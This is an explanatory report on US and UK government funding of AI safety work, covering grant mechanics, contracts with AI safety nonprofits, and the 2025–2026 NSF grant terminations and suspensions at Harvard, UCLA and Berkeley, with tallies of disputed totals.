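# The 2025 US grant terminations, the renamed AI safety institutes, and the political risk of government funding

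## How does government money reach AI safety organizations?

AI safety is research on keeping artificial intelligence systems reliable and under human control, and on limiting the harm people can do with them. Companies, private foundations and governments all pay for it. Governments began funding it on a visible scale in 2023, when the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, opened a grant program for safe AI systems and the UK set up the task force that became its AI Safety Institute.

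Two years later that support looked less secure. During 2025 the US government cancelled well over a thousand science grants before their end dates, and both the US and the UK removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. For nonprofits in the field, these events raised the issue of political risk, the chance that a funder ends, shrinks or redirects support because its priorities changed rather than because the work was poor. The size of that risk depends a good deal on the legal form of the funding and on who signed the agreement.

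### Grants, cooperative agreements and contracts

A federal grant is money that a US agency awards for a public purpose, usually over several years and under written terms. *Federal Grants-in-Aid Administration* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) counts at least 1,183 federal grant programs that had funding in fiscal year 2025. Some programs divide their money by a formula based on factors such as a state's population. Science agencies mostly run competitions and have wide discretion over who wins and how much they receive.

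Federal law distinguishes grants from purchases by the agency's main purpose. Under the United States Code's chapter *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), an agency uses a procurement contract when it mainly wants to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. It uses a grant when it mainly wants to support a public purpose authorized by Congress and does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. It uses a cooperative agreement for the same purpose when it does expect to be substantially involved.

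A grant fits a small laboratory that studies why language models mislead their users and publishes what it learns. If the same laboratory builds a test for officials to run on new models, a contract fits, because the laboratory is selling a service. Grants and cooperative agreements come under the Uniform Guidance, the government-wide rules written by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), while contracts come under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, according to a comparison Colorado State University wrote for its researchers.

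### From appropriation to close-out

Every grant starts with an appropriation, in which Congress gives an agency money for a program and often a deadline for committing it. The Office of Management and Budget then apportions the money to the agency, which allots it among its programs. The agency then publishes a call for applications. Once the agency and its chosen applicant have signed a grant agreement, the money is normally "obligated", meaning that the government has made a legally binding commitment. Payment is a separate, later step, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Understanding Federal Agency Grant Disbursement, Payment Processes, and "Freezes"* (2025).

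For example, NSF posted the call for its safe AI program, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), in February 2023, with deadlines that May and in January 2024. A program officer reads each proposal, usually along with three to ten outside experts, and recommends to a division director whether to fund it. A grants officer then checks the business side and signs the award. Only the grants officer can commit NSF's money, so a researcher who hires staff before the signature does so at their own risk, even if a program officer has been encouraging.

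Most federal grantees spend their own money first and then ask the agency to repay it, in what officials call a draw-down request, rather than receiving the award as a lump sum. A grantee therefore needs cash in the bank and is usually waiting to be repaid for some wages. Agencies can pause these repayments without terminating the grant. A pause may cover one grantee, one program or a whole payment system, and in January 2025 OMB proposed a pause on all federal financial assistance.

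NSF grantees must submit a progress report at least 90 days before each budget period ends and a final report within 120 days after the grant expires. At close-out, NSF reconciles the grantee's spending with its own payments and shuts the accounts. Any organization that spends $1 million or more of federal award money in a year must also submit an audit to the government.

Because agencies pay out much of an award long after signing it, a termination normally takes away only the unspent balance, which is the part the agency has not yet paid. The award's face value is the full sum in the agreement, including whatever the grantee has already spent. For example, the most that NSF offered for a smaller project under the 2023 call was $800,000 over three years. If NSF ended such an award after paying out $500,000, the grantee would lose $300,000, though a list of cancelled grants might well show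 $800,000. Totals at face value therefore overstate the loss, especially for grants that were nearly finished.

### Who won the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems money

NSF planned to spend $20 million under the call, split evenly between fiscal years 2023 and 2024, on about nine awards a year. Larger projects could request up to $1.5 million over four years. NSF's private partners were Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, a quarter of the planned total. The partners could observe the review process and read unsigned reviews, but NSF alone chose which projects to fund. Researchers received the donors' money as part of a federal award, on federal conditions, so it was presumably as exposed to termination as NSF's own money.

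The first round gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of close to $1 million each, according to the National Science Foundation's October 2023 announcement, *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*. Every recipient listed is a university or a university's research institute, although independent research laboratories and similar nonprofits in the US could also apply.

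The subject matter may explain part of the pattern. Most of the 11 projects deal with robots, self-driving cars, power systems or the theory of learning by trial and reward. Most AI safety nonprofits focus on systems that generate text or other sequences, and only two of the projects, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois, are plainly about such systems. NSF also ruled out research on securing AI systems against adversaries. That would have excluded much of the work on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), which is a specialty of several of these nonprofits.

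NSF made further awards after the first round. CPS-VO, a website for researchers in the field, lists a project under the program that was not among the original 11, *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*. The listing service GrantEngine shows another award from the partnership between NSF and Open Philanthropy, worth up to $400,000 and running until July 2027. In its call, NSF planned $10 million for this second year, but its program page for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* doesn't give the total awarded.

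The same page now marks the program as archived, so it takes no new proposals. The archiving alone is weak evidence of a political decision, because the call was set up from the start to cover two fiscal years with two deadlines, and the second deadline passed a year before the change of administration.

### Subawards, contracts and the safety institutes

A nonprofit can also receive federal grant money indirectly, when a university that wins a grant passes part of it to the nonprofit as a subaward. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agency then generally deals only with the university. Grants.gov, the federal website for funding calls, does not show how to apply for a subaward. This arrangement is awkward for a small organization, because its income depends on an agreement it did not sign, with an agency it may never have spoken to.

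Contracts are the more visible route, and the buyer is often an AI safety institute. These institutes are government offices that mainly test what advanced AI models can do, including whether they have dangerous abilities, and also write guidance. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its name changed again after President Trump ordered the executive branch in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the Department of Commerce explains on its page *Super Intelligence*. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the newest name, lists evaluations, voluntary agreements with developers, guidelines and work with other agencies among the center's tasks, but not grantmaking.

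The UK institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, tests models too, but it also gives grants. Its Challenge Fund offers universities and nonprofits between £50,000 and £200,000 per project, normally paid monthly in arrears, according to the institute's *Grants* page. The institute also backs The Alignment Project, a fund with money from government, industry and philanthropy. The fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round.

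The maximum value of a government agreement can be much larger than the amount ordered under it. CAISI buys tests of what AI models know about chemical and biological weapons from SecureBio, a US nonprofit that works on biological threats. In August 2025 NIST signed a basic ordering agreement with SecureBio for this work, which set the terms for future orders but was not itself an order. The ceiling was $3 million, but Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, a record on a contract-tracking site, lists only one order under the agreement, for $331,800, or 11% of the ceiling. This work is also open to companies. Signature Science (2025), a company in Texas, announced the same kind of agreement that October.

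NIST asked for bids on this purchase as part of the US AI Safety Institute's mission, in a call preserved in G2Xchange's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*. It signed with SecureBio two months after the institute dropped "safety" from its name, so at least one line of safety spending continued after the renaming.

Something similar happened in Britain, on a larger scale. The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In February 2024 DSIT paid Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research group whose work goes well beyond AI, about £155,000 to write test tasks for AI systems. DSIT held no competition because, according to its notice *Creating suites of tasks ('evals')* (2024), nobody else could supply the service. In July 2025, five months after the UK institute changed its name, Rethink Priorities'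 British arm won a contract, which drew 18 bids, to support the institute's research on cyber and autonomous capabilities. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) lists the total value as £5 million, up from an initial estimate of £2.5 million.

### Nonprofits with government awards

The European Commission is a newer customer. Its AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the EU's AI Act, chose a consortium led by the nonprofit FAR.AI for three years of work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio and the French organization SaferAI, and the subcontractors include GovAI, a research group on AI governance, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). SecureBio (2026) called the contract its second major government contract for such tests, after the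 one from CAISI. FAR.AI did not say how much the contract was worth. The whole tender, which the Commission split into six lots, was worth about €9 million, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

The UK government also pays smaller sums through contracts, and publishes notices of them on its Find a Tender website. One notice records a contract with SaferAI. Another, *International Resource* (2025), covers the International AI Safety Report, for which the UK hired Mila, an academic AI institute in Quebec. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, names DSIT as a funder on its *Support Us* page but doesn't give an amount.

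| Recipient | Government body | Date | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | DSIT | February 2024 | £155,012 | DSIT |
| Mila | UK government | May 2025 | £720,000 | Find a Tender |
| Rethink Priorities UK | DSIT, for the UK institute | July 2025 | £5 million | DSIT |
| SecureBio | NIST, for CAISI | August 2025 | $3 million ceiling, $331,800 committed | Federal Compass |
| SaferAI | DSIT | October 2025 | £63,543 | Find a Tender |
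| FAR.AI and partners | European Commission | February 2026 (announced) | Part of a tender of about €9 million | FAR.AI, BABL AI |
| Epoch AI | DSIT | Undated | No figure | Epoch AI |

This list is short, and it includes Mila only under a broad definition of "AI safety nonprofit". It is probably incomplete, since subawards are hard to trace and some winners of UK grants may belong on it. But no entry is a US science grant. Independent AI safety nonprofits have seldom directly held the kind of funding that was terminated in 2025, so the terminations are better evidence of how the US government treats its grantees in general than of what happened to these groups.

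Organizations can also work with a government without depending on its money. The UK task force that preceded the institute had 11 partner organizations by its second progress report, including Redwood Research, Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety. OpenMined, another partner, published the list without any funding amounts. The list also included ARC Evals, now called METR. METR is a partner of the UK institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, but describes itself as "funded by donations".

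Contract notices do not give a recipient's total income, so the exact share that comes from government is hard to determine, but the nonprofits' own publications suggest it is small. Epoch AI gets most of its funding from grants and donations. FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists no government agency among the principal supporters. One private grant in April 2025, which Good Ventures lists as *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*, provided $6.65 million over two years. FAR.AI's European contract is one of six lots in a tender of about €9 million, and FAR.AI shares that lot with five other organizations over three years.

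## What did the National Science Foundation cancel in 2025?

NSF ended about 1,750 grants between mid-April and late May 2025. It chose most of them for their subject, especially diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which covers efforts to bring more women, minorities and other underrepresented groups into a field. Nearly 200 lost their funding because they belonged to Harvard University, regardless of subject. In late July, NSF suspended another 280 grants at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). AI safety researchers can easily avoid diversity research, but they have little control over whether the White House gets into a dispute with their university.

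### From the executive orders to the notices

President Trump signed several executive orders against DEI soon after taking office in January 2025. One directed agencies to terminate "equity-related" grants, Higher Ed Dive reported. That month the administration also tried to freeze payments on existing NSF awards, but a court intervened, according to a New York Times report in The Spokesman-Review.

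NSF then began searching tens of thousands of existing grants for hundreds of DEI-related terms, NPR (2025) reported in February. The terms included "diverse" and "underrepresented." One researcher, who studies how fatherhood changes the brain, had used both words in her proposal because she didn't want to study only the affluent white fathers found around a university.

In October 2024 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas released a report on NSF grants for projects that began between January 2021 and April 2024. Republican committee staff had used another list of keywords to flag research they considered "often based on neo-Marxist theories", according to ProPublica. NSF later took search terms from this report.

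The terminations started in the week of April 14. *NSF Terminates Grants and Dismantles Advisory Committees* (2025), published by FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, put the first wave at more than 406 grants. It also reported that members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led, had recently visited NSF and told staff to terminate current grants and stop making new ones. NSF disbanded 12 advisory committees and froze new awards while staff checked them against the executive order on DEI, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter for biologists.

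On Friday, April 18, as the notices went out, NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, published a statement of priorities, which is on the agency's page *Updates on Priorities* (2025). The statement kept NSF's two long-standing tests for an award, intellectual merit and "broader impacts" (benefit to society), but narrowed what could count as a benefit. Efforts to widen participation in science now had to be open to everyone and "should not preference some groups at the expense of others". Projects whose benefits went mainly to groups defined by a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, no longer fit NSF's priorities. Researchers could still study such groups where the scientific question required it, for example when developing technology for people with disabilities.

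NSF applied this guidance to existing awards as well as new ones. A 2010 law lists wider participation by women and underrepresented groups among the goals that a project's broader impacts can serve. Many grantees had written about that goal to strengthen their proposals, and those passages now counted against them.

Panchanathan resigned on April 24. The next day, NSF announced 701 more terminations, according to *National Science Foundation accelerates purge of research grants* (Doyle, 2025). Subtracting both waves from NSF's later total leaves roughly 650 grants terminated between April 25 and May 21. These included the nearly 200 Harvard awards counted in *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (American Educational Research Association, 2025).

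### What a grantee received

NSF emailed each notice to the institution's research office and then amended the award to give it an earlier end date. LSMCE (2025), a center funded through NSF's program for minority students in science, posted the text of a notice that took effect on May 2. NSF wrote in the notice that "each award was carefully and individually reviewed" and that it was ending certain awards because they "no longer effectuate the program goals or agency priorities". NSF also said the decision was final and could not be appealed.

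The notice is only a few sentences long. NSF did not say which priority was at issue or which part of the project conflicted with it, and it did not accuse the grantee of poor work or of breaking any rule. On its website, the agency said it would not accept appeals because it had alleged no deficiency for the grantee to dispute. Grantees therefore seem to have had less recourse within the agency than if they had been accused of misconduct.

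Grantees had to guess why their awards were cancelled. Casey Fiesler, whose award supported research on AI literacy, suspected that the cause was the word "misinformation" in its abstract. Jessica Rosenberg, who led a project on quantum education, told the American Institute of Physics that the cause was probably a discussion of underrepresented groups in the proposal. Her project was cancelled even though quantum science was supposed to be a priority of the administration. Her lab laid off three researchers it had hired to start in August.

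The University of Minnesota's *NSF Award Terminations and Statement of Priorities* reported six terminations on April 18 alone. Terminations took effect immediately, and grantees had 30 days to send NSF an itemized account of their costs. NSF would repay allowable costs up to the termination date in one final payment, which could not be corrected later. A small organization that missed an invoice in that month would presumably have had to cover that cost itself.

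In July 2026, NSF gave a different account of its review in a lawsuit by University of California researchers. It told the court that it had used the Cruz report's terms and an internal search tool to find grants "using general criteria", without assessing each one individually. NSF also did not match search terms to particular grants, according to Higher Ed Dive, which reported the filing. The filing covers only awards to University of California researchers, but NSF sent form letters across the country, so there is little reason to think that grantees elsewhere got the careful individual review that the notice described.

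### The list of 1,752 grants

NSF published a spreadsheet of the grants it had terminated as of May 21, 2025. It listed 1,752 grants with a face value of $1.4 billion, according to *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* by COSSA, an association of social science organizations. The STEM Education directorate, which funds teaching and training in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, lost 839 grants worth $888 million. The Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences directorate lost 320 grants worth $91 million. The remaining 593 were spread over the rest of the agency, including computing.

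STEM education accounted for just under half of the canceled grants and about 65% of the money. Its awards averaged over $1 million each, compared with about $280,000 in the social sciences, and many existed specifically to widen participation. NSF's biggest single loss was the $9 million left to spend at the coordinating hub of INCLUDES, an initiative to make the scientific workforce more diverse, according to Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*.

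A student project, *An Analysis of Funding Patterns, Directorates, and Geographic Distribution* (Tarar, Zhou and Elzamzami, 2025), labeled 1,357 of 1,986 disrupted grants, or 68%, as focused on DEI. The share was 81% in STEM education but 47% in mathematics and the physical sciences. The project relied on keywords, so its labels are rough and have some of the same weaknesses as NSF's search. Even so, a substantial minority of the grants apparently had nothing to do with DEI, and the actions against Harvard and UCLA help to explain why.

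### Harvard and UCLA

The administration alleged that both universities had violated anti-discrimination law, including by failing to protect Jewish students from antisemitism. It did not claim that the research itself was discriminatory. NSF terminated about 75% of Harvard's research grants, according to Nature's *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities*. The terminated grants included work on supernovae and miniature chemical computing devices. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the Harvard terminations illegal.

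At the end of July, NSF suspended grants to UCLA rather than terminating them. In this case the administration also objected that the university had let transgender women compete on women's sports teams. Zinshteyn's *White House Used Keyword Screening to Kill Billions in California Research Grants*, written for the news organization CalMatters, reported that the administration later demanded $1.2 billion from the university to settle the matter. In August a judge ordered the administration to release the grant money.

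In *NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value*, Shan (2025) counted 280 suspended grants with a total face value of over $179 million, of which $90 million was unspent. UCLA had therefore already received about half of the money. The largest award, a $25 million grant to UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, had only $5 million left.

The $179 million figure seems slightly too high for 280 grants. Shan's breakdown by field adds up to $169.8 million. NSF had terminated seven other UCLA grants, worth $9.6 million, earlier in the year. Adding these gives $179.4 million, so the $179 million probably covers 287 grants.

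Only three of the 280 suspended grants were in STEM education. The mathematical and physical sciences had 76, computing had 65, and most of the others were in geosciences and engineering. Across all fields, 83 of the grants were parts of collaborative projects with other institutions. An AI safety nonprofit with a subaward from one of these grants could have lost that income because of a dispute over campus protests and sports teams, even if it had no connection to either.

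### Why published totals disagree

NSF has not updated its public list since June 2025, so the list never included the UCLA suspensions. Most later figures come from Grant Witness, an independent tracker. Noam Ross, a computational researcher, and Scott Delaney, a Harvard epidemiologist, started it in March 2025. It first covered the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, and added NSF in April.

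The tracker's staff and volunteers collect reports from researchers, court filings and official lists. They check these against federal award numbers and USAspending.gov, the government's spending database, according to Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* (2025). They mark a grant as "possibly reinstated", not fully reinstated, until a researcher or the spending database shows that payments have resumed.

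Grant Witness openly aims to help advocates and litigants, and Delaney lost his own grants in the action against Harvard. But the data can be checked against public records, and the project has corrected errors that inflated its totals. In January 2026, for example, *Removal of court-reported reinstatments with no termination* (Scott, 2026) announced that the project had dropped 362 NIH grants. Grant Witness had listed them as terminated because courts had ordered their reinstatement, then realized that some had not been renewed. Undercounting is probably the larger problem, because nobody reports some of the quieter cuts.

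Four choices account for most of the disagreement between published totals:

- **The date of the count.** Grant Witness' *NSF Summary*, an undated snapshot, lists 1,043 grants, which would fit late April 2025. NSF's list had 1,752 less than a month later.
- **Suspensions.** Grant Witness counts them as terminations, because NSF's grant conditions don't define the difference and grantees lose access to the money either way.
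- **Reinstatements.** Some totals include every grant that NSF ever cut off, and others only those still without funding.
- **Face value or unspent balance.** NSF's $1.4 billion is face value, while Grant Witness usually gives the money left to spend.

| Date of count | Grants | Value | What the value measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 21, 2025 | 1,752 terminated | $1.4 billion | Face value | COSSA |
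| August 29, 2025 | 1,552 cancelled, plus 417 possibly reinstated | About $860 million | Unspent, cancelled grants only | Physics Today |
| March 23, 2026 | Not stated | $693 million | Unspent, without reinstated grants | Grant Witness |
| June 16, 2026 | Not stated | $762 million | Unspent when NSF first cut off the grant, for grants then terminated | Scott |

Grant Witness's August 2025 count fits NSF's list fairly well. Adding the 280 UCLA suspensions to NSF's 1,752 gives 2,032 grants, and Grant Witness had 1,969, including those possibly reinstated. The difference may come from awards that had already ended or were being closed out, which Grant Witness excludes. Shan's August 1 post gave a total of more than 2,600 terminations, which doesn't fit any of the other counts and is best ignored.

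The dollar figures are harder to compare. By March 2026 the unspent total had fallen from about $860 million to $693 million, according to Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026). Reinstatements probably explain much of the fall, since the total excludes grants whose funding has been restored, and the Harvard ruling came between the two figures. In June, Scott's *NSF grant data update* (2026) put the total at $762 million, which looks like a new wave of cuts worth about $70 million.

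The increase came mostly from a change of method. Grant Witness had been using the latest payment data, so a terminated grant's unspent balance shrank whenever NSF made another payment on it. It now uses the balance on the day NSF first cut off the grant. In the earlier example, NSF had paid out $500,000 of an $800,000 award when it ended the grant. If NSF then reimbursed $50,000 in wages from before the termination, the old method would show a loss of $250,000 and the new one $300,000. The new grants that NSF cut off that spring had a face value of about $21 million, so they could explain less than a third of the increase.

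The best available figure for the money grantees had lost and not recovered by mid-2026 is therefore $762 million, though it may be a little high because of such late repayments. That is a little over half of the $1.4 billion in NSF's own list.

NIH grantees lost considerably more. By November 2025 the administration had frozen or terminated about $2.3 billion in unspent funds across nearly 2,500 NIH grants, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. The average was about $920,000 per grant, compared with about $550,000 for the NSF grants in the August count. Science News put the two agencies' combined total for 2025 at more than 3,800 grants and about $3 billion, which would make NIH's share roughly three quarters of the money. The agencies chose their targets in similar ways. NIH searched for terms such as "health equity" and "structural racism", although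 Higher Ed Dive found that its list was much shorter than NSF's. NIH also told the court that it had specifically looked for grants at the University of California's ten campuses.

### The new round in 2026

The terminations nearly stopped after the summer of 2025. Disruptions resumed on a small scale the next spring. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) lists 19 affected grants in April and May 2026. Eighteen were suspensions at the University of California, Berkeley. The other was a termination, the first Grant Witness had found since 2025, and Ross thought NSF had ended the grant because of its diversity topic.

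NSF gave a new justification for the Berkeley suspensions. In a letter of April 13, it alleged that the lead researcher on each grant had failed to disclose foreign funding, and wrote that "opportunities to cure are not appropriate". Berkeleyside, a local news site that obtained the letter, reported that most of the countries named were US allies and that only one grant involved an allegation about China. The suspended projects included research on the skin color of poison frogs and on autonomous driving.

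Several of the researchers said they had received no such money. Markita Landry, a chemist accused of hiding British funding, could think of no financial or academic tie to Britain. Another, Ari Krakowski, had once held a grant from a US foundation and wondered whether the foundation had foreign donors. NSF declined to say what evidence it had. Some of the allegations could still be correct, since the disclosure rules also cover funding that a researcher has only applied for.

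Ross suspects that NSF was looking for a way around the courts, which had blocked its earlier terminations at the university. NSF had already terminated two of the 18 grants in 2025 and restored them under a court order, which suggests Ross may be right but doesn't prove it. The sums were modest, because the $21 million is face value and many of the grantees had already spent most of their awards. Landry was about two thirds of the way through a $600,000 grant, which would leave around $200,000.

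The true number of disrupted grants may be higher than 19, because suspensions don't appear in public grant records. Grantees can also run out of money without NSF taking any formal action. Nature reported in May 2026 that a Yale-led program on predicting pandemics was still waiting for more than $2 million that NSF owed it for the previous year. A program officer had approved the payment in January. Many of the team's 40 members had already left.

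### The reasons for the cuts, and the critics' answer

NSF defended the terminations mainly on grounds of fairness and efficiency. Panchanathan wrote in the April statement that the agency's work should "create opportunities for all Americans everywhere". The agency also said it had to ensure that "taxpayer dollars are spent in the most efficient way possible", which meant dropping awards that no longer matched its priorities. It argued that misinformation research "could be used to infringe on the constitutionally protected speech rights" of Americans.

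In its 2026 budget request, the White House proposed cutting "woke social, behavioral, and economic sciences" along with climate and clean energy research, while maintaining level funding for AI and quantum science, according to WBHM's *Scientists reel as turmoil roils National Science Foundation*.

Critics first attacked the claim about efficiency. "There is nothing efficient about this," said Ashley Dayer of Virginia Tech, who lost a $1.5 million grant for a study of bird feeding. Stopping a study halfway leaves the government with unfinished work for the money it has already spent. NSF admitted to the court in 2026 that it had not considered what researchers would lose and had not moved the money from the canceled grants to other projects.

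The fairness argument is harder to dismiss, since people can reasonably disagree about whether public money should fund programs for particular groups. Several states sued anyway, calling the cuts arbitrary and capricious. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argued that federal support had helped double the number of women in science and engineering between 1995 and 2017. The University of California researchers also argued that NSF had violated the First Amendment by punishing a point of view. They could cite a statement to the court in which NSF and other agencies said they had cut grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration".

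Accounts also conflict over who decided which grants to cancel. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the White House "is not involved in which proposals get funding" at NSF. Three months later Democracy Forward, a legal group that often sues the administration, released internal NSF messages from Zachary Terrell, a DOGE affiliate at the agency. On May 19, 2025, Terrell wrote that the White House had just sent a list of misinformation grants to terminate. The messages also suggest that Terrell used a list from the Florida governor's office and recommended ending grants in programs that Congress had required NSF to run, according to FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026).

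A White House spokesperson replied that Kratsios had been speaking only for his own office, and defended DOGE's part in the cuts, saying it had given agencies guidance in line with the executive order on DEI. Kratsios was talking about which proposals get funded, so his statement could be accurate for new awards. But Terrell's message is hard to reconcile with the idea that NSF alone decided which existing grants to end.

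## Which AI research lost its grants?

NSF cancelled some AI research because of its subject, and most of the known examples concerned misinformation, deepfakes or bias. Little evidence suggests that it targeted technical safety research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended even in unfamiliar conditions. Some of that research was still at risk because NSF searched for words that safety researchers also use and cut off nearly 500 grants at Harvard and UCLA regardless of subject.

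### How much computing research NSF cut

Much of NSF's AI research comes under its Computer and Information Science and Engineering directorate. An undated breakdown by Grant Witness shows 85 terminated grants there, worth $44.6 million. Its figures for STEM education match those that the education news site EdSurge (2025) reported on May 5, which were 417 terminated grants worth more than $322 million. Its total of 1,043 grants is close to the 1,041 April terminations that Thimons analyzed in *NSF Grant Terminations Under the Trump Administration* (2025). The breakdown therefore leaves out about 700 terminations across NSF in May, including Harvard's, and the later suspensions at UCLA, so the count of 85 excludes any computing grants among them.

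Calculating a termination rate also requires the number of grants active at the time. The best available basis for an estimate is the roughly 90,000 awards from 2018 through 2025 that Tarar and colleagues downloaded from NSF, which averages about 11,250 a year. If a typical award lasts three to five years, about 34,000 to 56,000 were active in spring 2025.

Computing's share of those awards is harder to estimate. At UCLA, 65 of the 280 suspended grants (23%) were in computing. The national share is probably lower because UCLA has a large engineering school, so the table below uses an assumed share of 15%.

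| Group and period | Terminated grants | Active grants (estimated) | Termination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of NSF, to May 21, 2025 | 1,752 (COSSA) | 34,000 to 56,000, from the awards in Tarar and colleagues | 3% to 5% |
| All of NSF, April 2025 | 1,043 (Grant Witness) | 34,000 to 56,000, from the same awards | 2% to 3% |
| Computing, April 2025 | 85 (Grant Witness) | 5,100 to 8,400, assuming 15% of NSF's awards | 1% to 2% |

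The termination rate for computing grants is only a rough estimate, but it was probably below NSF's average. Computing accounted for 8% of the April terminations and likely more than 8% of active grants.

NSF's heavy cuts to STEM education and the social sciences raised the average, so computing's below-average losses don't mean NSF protected it. Without those two directorates, computing accounts for 24% of the April terminations, close to its share of the suspended grants at UCLA. It lost 85 grants, while the mathematical and physical sciences, which have one of NSF's two largest research budgets, lost 30. Among the natural sciences and engineering, computing seems to have done about as badly as its size would suggest.

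### Misinformation, deepfakes and AI literacy

The Grant Witness breakdown doesn't separate AI from the rest of computing, so the best evidence about specific topics comes from reporters who saw lists of cancelled grants. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) describes a spreadsheet of about 430 grants cancelled in the first wave. Nearly two dozen, or about 5%, dealt with disinformation, election security, protecting computer-controlled physical systems, or a cybersecurity scholarship program. Others covered deepfake detection and advances in AI. *Federal science cuts roil university labs*, an Associated Press story in the Indianapolis Business Journal, mentions a computer scientist who was studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information.

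Whether these grants count as AI safety depends on the definition. A broad definition would include deepfake detection, because it limits the harm people can do with AI, and research on bias, because treating some groups worse than others is one way a system can fail. But neither is close to the work of most AI safety nonprofits, which test models for dangerous abilities or study how to keep them under control.

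NSF's free-speech objection to misinformation research has some merit, since a government that pays for tools to suppress false claims may influence which claims people regard as false. But NSF also cancelled studies of how people think, including one at MIT on why people accept or reject misinformation and how to correct it.

NSF ended the MIT grant on April 18, 2025, about ten weeks before it was due to finish. The agency had committed $881,188 to the project, according to The Tech's *The NSF terminates multiple MIT-affiliated grants* (2025). The project began in July 2021, so the researchers had presumably spent most of the money already.

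Casey Fiesler, a professor of information science at the University of Colorado Boulder, was studying how to build AI literacy, which is people's understanding of what AI systems do and where they go wrong. Late on the same Friday, she learned that NSF had terminated her grant for this work more than a year early. It was one of three NSF grants she had received, and Miller and Zimmer's *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025), a New York Times report, quotes her calling it "the one that I thought was totally safe".

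NSF gave Fiesler no official explanation. Her guess that the word "misinformation" was the reason is plausible, because NSF announced its position on misinformation that same day and described AI as one of the administration's priorities. Her guess may be impossible to confirm, since NSF did not match its search terms to particular grants, at least at the University of California, and may have no record of which word led to the decision.

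### How a word search can catch safety research

NSF had searched existing grants for the terms in Senator Cruz's report. When researchers asked which words to avoid, it replied on its priorities page, "There is not a list of words." That reply was advice for new proposals, so it doesn't strictly conflict with the search, but researchers with existing grants would have been wrong to find it reassuring.

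Many of the flagged words have technical meanings. "Bias" can mean prejudice, but to a statistician it is a systematic error, and in a neural network it is a number added to a unit's input. Grant Witness warns that searches for words such as "trans" can also match parts of longer words, such as "transcription". Democrats on the House science committee found that Cruz's staff had mistaken "biodiversity" for a reference to DEI, Miller and Zimmer reported. A grant for research on the retina lost $490,000 in unspent money. The reason is unclear, but Science News noted that the researchers had written about the "diversity" of immune cells.

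Technical safety researchers use flagged words too. UCLA and the University of Illinois shared a project in the National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program on checking the output of AI systems that generate sequences, such as text. The NSF summary lists preventing "bias and discrimination in AI technologies" among the expected benefits. In Siebel School's *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, Han Zhao and Tong Zhang, two Illinois researchers in the same program, describe inconsistent answers from a language model as a possible cause of "misinformation". A search for that word would flag their project, even though they were trying to fix a software fault and had no interest in policing anyone's speech.

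Flagged words also appear in the outreach part of an abstract, whatever the research topic. For example, NSF cancelled a conference on geometry and topology, and Noam Ross of Grant Witness told WBHM that the organizers may have mentioned scholarships for students from underrepresented communities. AI safety researchers had the same reason as other researchers to include such plans.

Tarar and colleagues found DEI keywords in 57% of the disrupted computing grants, compared with 68% of all disrupted grants. A keyword match may be weak evidence of why NSF ended a grant, so the 57% figure doesn't establish how many it cut because of DEI. In Massachusetts, the keywords matched 185 of the 257 disrupted grants, but nearly 200 of the 257 were at Harvard, and NSF did not choose those by subject. Even if the keywords matched every disrupted grant in the state outside Harvard, they must also have matched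 at least 120 at Harvard, or more than 60% of its disrupted grants. The problem may be smaller elsewhere, since the keywords matched only 45% of disrupted grants in California.

### Grants lost because of the university

NSF's termination notice to Harvard on May 12, 2025 covered many unrelated grants. *Declaration of John Shaw* (2025), a sworn statement by Harvard's vice provost for research, cites as examples a $1 million grant to study how animals regrow limbs and a $351,588 grant for research with neural networks on how regions of the brain work together. Neither grant has any obvious connection to diversity or misinformation.

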